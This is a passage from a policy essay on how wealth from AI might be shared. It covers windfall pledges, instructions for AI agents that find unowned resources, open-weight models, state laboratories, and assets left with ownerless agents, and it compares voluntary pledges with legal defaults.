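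Property rights for AI could leave people with a smaller share of the economy for a long time. Salib and Goldstein consider a case where AI systems consume half of all resources, so people would be better off only once the economy was twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If those rights raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, that would take 36 years. To reduce inequality, they propose taxing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems own them. Unlike a pledge, the tax would be mandatory.

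A windfall clause signed by the developer would miss most of this wealth. Suppose an AI earned $2 trillion in 2026 and paid a tenth of that to the company that built it. The company's $200 billion would fall in the 1% bracket, and the company would owe about $740 million. If the company owned the AI and all its earnings, it would owe about $159 billion. The AI could sign its own clause once it had the right to make contracts, but it might have no more reason to sign than companies do.

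### What should an AI do with things nobody owns?

An AI agent might also find resources that have no owner, such as unregistered domain names. The traditional rule gives them to whoever takes possession of them first. According to The Texas Lawbook, the plaintiff in *Shin v. ICON Foundation*, a California federal case, relied on this rule to argue that he owned cryptocurrency tokens because he had taken possession of them.

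Rules that give a resource to whoever takes it first tend to be replaced once the resource becomes valuable. Domain names originally went to whoever registered them first, and speculators bought names that matched famous trademarks to resell them. American courts sided with the trademark owners, and Congress wrote this into law in 1999. Street parking often changes similarly, from first come, first served to permits for residents. AI agents could claim a resource much faster than people can, so there might be little left by the time the law changed.

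Developers could instead instruct their AI systems to take nothing, to take up to a limit, or to take and share. Suppose ten equally capable agents find an unowned resource worth $100 million. If the winner keeps everything, each agent can spend up to $10 million for a one-in-ten chance, and together they could spend as much as the resource is worth. The table compares this case with the three instructions.

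| Instruction | Most that the agents would spend on racing | What happens to the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Take freely | $100 million | One agent's owner gets it all |
| Take nothing | Nothing | Nobody uses it |
| Take up to $10 million each | Nothing | Each owner gets a tenth |
| Take it and give away half | $50 million | One owner keeps $50 million and other people get $50 million |

The safest instruction for an AI that cannot tell whether something has an owner is to take nothing. A wallet left in a restaurant may look abandoned, but its owner may come back for it. But under this instruction, useful things go to waste or are taken by agents that were not given it.

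A limit works only if it applies to each owner rather than each agent. Otherwise, in this example, an owner who ran five copies of the same agent could take half the resource. The limit would also have to fall as more owners joined, or they would start racing again.

For things that clearly have no owner, taking and sharing seems the best of the three options. It puts the resource to use and gives agents less reason to race for it. It is also easier to justify than sharing ordinary profits, because the agent did not make the resource and had no earlier claim to it. But somebody would have to value what the agent took and decide who received the other half.

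A pledge triggered at 0.1% of world output lets a signatory keep everything it acquires below that level. If a signatory's agents acquired unowned resources worth $100 billion in 2026, and it had no other profits, it would owe nothing. If they acquired $1 trillion, it would owe $8.7 billion and keep more than 99%. A hundred signatories could each take $126 billion, a tenth of world output in total, without sharing any of it. A company that held on to what its agents found might not report a profit until it sold some of it.

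An instruction built into the AI could apply from the first dollar and cover every user of that model, including those who had never signed a pledge. But customers might prefer a rival's model that took more for them, so a single developer would struggle to keep the instruction without a law that applied to its competitors.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, and 5,000 companies each use it to earn $200 million a year. Together they make $1 trillion, yet no windfall clause would collect any of it, and the developer might have earned very little. The developer could add a sharing rule to the model's licence, but it would have to identify the model's users and sue them in many countries. Users could also retrain the model to ignore an instruction to share. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent built on open-source code may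 have contributors around the world, so even its makers may be hard to identify. Ordinary taxes on the users' profits would work better, although the money would stay in the countries that collected it.

A state laboratory might earn no profits, since a government could use its AI to run factories, cut the cost of public services or strengthen its army. O'Keefe and colleagues count nations among the possible builders of windfall AI, but say that signatories other than for-profit companies would need a different measure from profit. One option is the country's share of world output. If AI raised that share from 20% to 40%, a pledge of 1% of the increase would come to about $250 billion a year at 2026 levels of world output. The country's own courts might refuse to enforce the pledge, so other governments would probably have to enforce it through a treaty.

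A firm that reinvests everything could become very valuable without the profits or payouts that trigger a promise. Suppose a company reports no profit for ten years while its value rises from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Its shareholders could become rich by selling some of their shares, but the company would owe nothing. A default rule could instead require the company to issue new shares to a public fund every year. If each issue equalled 0.5% of all its shares after the issue, the fund would own 4.9% of the company after ten years, worth about $490 billion. The fund would benefit from successful reinvestment, and the company would not need cash to pay it.

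The last case is an agent that keeps accumulating assets for an absent owner. If the owner has died, the agent and its assets should normally pass to the heirs, who may not know about them. If the owner was a company that has dissolved, Fagan would treat the AI as unowned and give it to whoever captures it first. Some owners might also hide to avoid tax or liability. Where capturing an AI would cost more than the captor would gain, Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty.

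*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registration system that would refuse agents whose ownership is unclear. An agent that lost contact with its owner would eventually lose its authority to act, and registered services would turn it away, so it could no longer earn money through them. Someone would still have to decide what to do with the money it already had.

A sharing default could treat the agent and its savings separately. The finder could keep the software and a tenth of the money, and the rest would go to a public fund. Keeping the software would give people a reason to look for the agent and use it. If the agent had $10 million, the finder would get $1 million and the fund $9 million, whereas a pure first-taker rule would give the finder everything. Public ownership has some precedent, since local authorities sometimes receive lost property that nobody claims.

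### The best case for starting with pledges

Companies can sign a pledge before governments agree on anything. If several did, lawmakers could see which definitions of profit worked and whether the distributor spent the money well. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that signing would also strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone, and give people something specific to discuss before anyone has a fortune to defend. A legislature could then extend the terms to companies that had refused, and those that had signed would have a good reason to support it.

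A norm can become law and still be unenforceable. In the mid-2000s, China revised its Company Law to require companies to observe social morality and bear social responsibilities, which O'Keefe and colleagues describe as an unenforceable aspiration. A general duty to share AI wealth could have the same problem unless the law also set an amount and named someone who could collect it.

A government could also bargain for a pledge. Some American cities and counties that subsidize private sports arenas have contracts that give the public a share if the owner later sells the team for a windfall price. Governments could attach a similar condition to AI research grants or subsidies for data centres. The condition would reach companies that would never volunteer, as long as they wanted the money. It would be easier to defend than an ordinary tax, because the public would get a return on its own spending.

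### The best case for imposing a default

Asking companies to sign voluntarily has not worked so far. Waiting is unlikely to help, because a company about to earn a windfall would have less reason to sign and more money to fight a law requiring it to share.

Pledges also cannot cover all of the wealth. Nobody can sign for an agent whose owner is unknown, and thousands of small users will not negotiate with a distributor. The people who would benefit from sharing cannot protect themselves by contract either, because most will never deal with the company or agent that has the money.

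The main objection to a law is that one country would probably share the money mostly at home, and AI businesses might move elsewhere. Lawmakers could also choose badly if they acted before they knew what AI wealth would look like. These are good reasons to keep using pledges for global sharing and to begin with a narrow law.

Ownerless AI agents are a sensible place to start. A legislature could require every agent that holds assets to have a registered owner, and send unclaimed assets to a public fund after paying whoever found them. Very few ownerless agents exist today, so the rule would cost almost no one money and would face little organized opposition.
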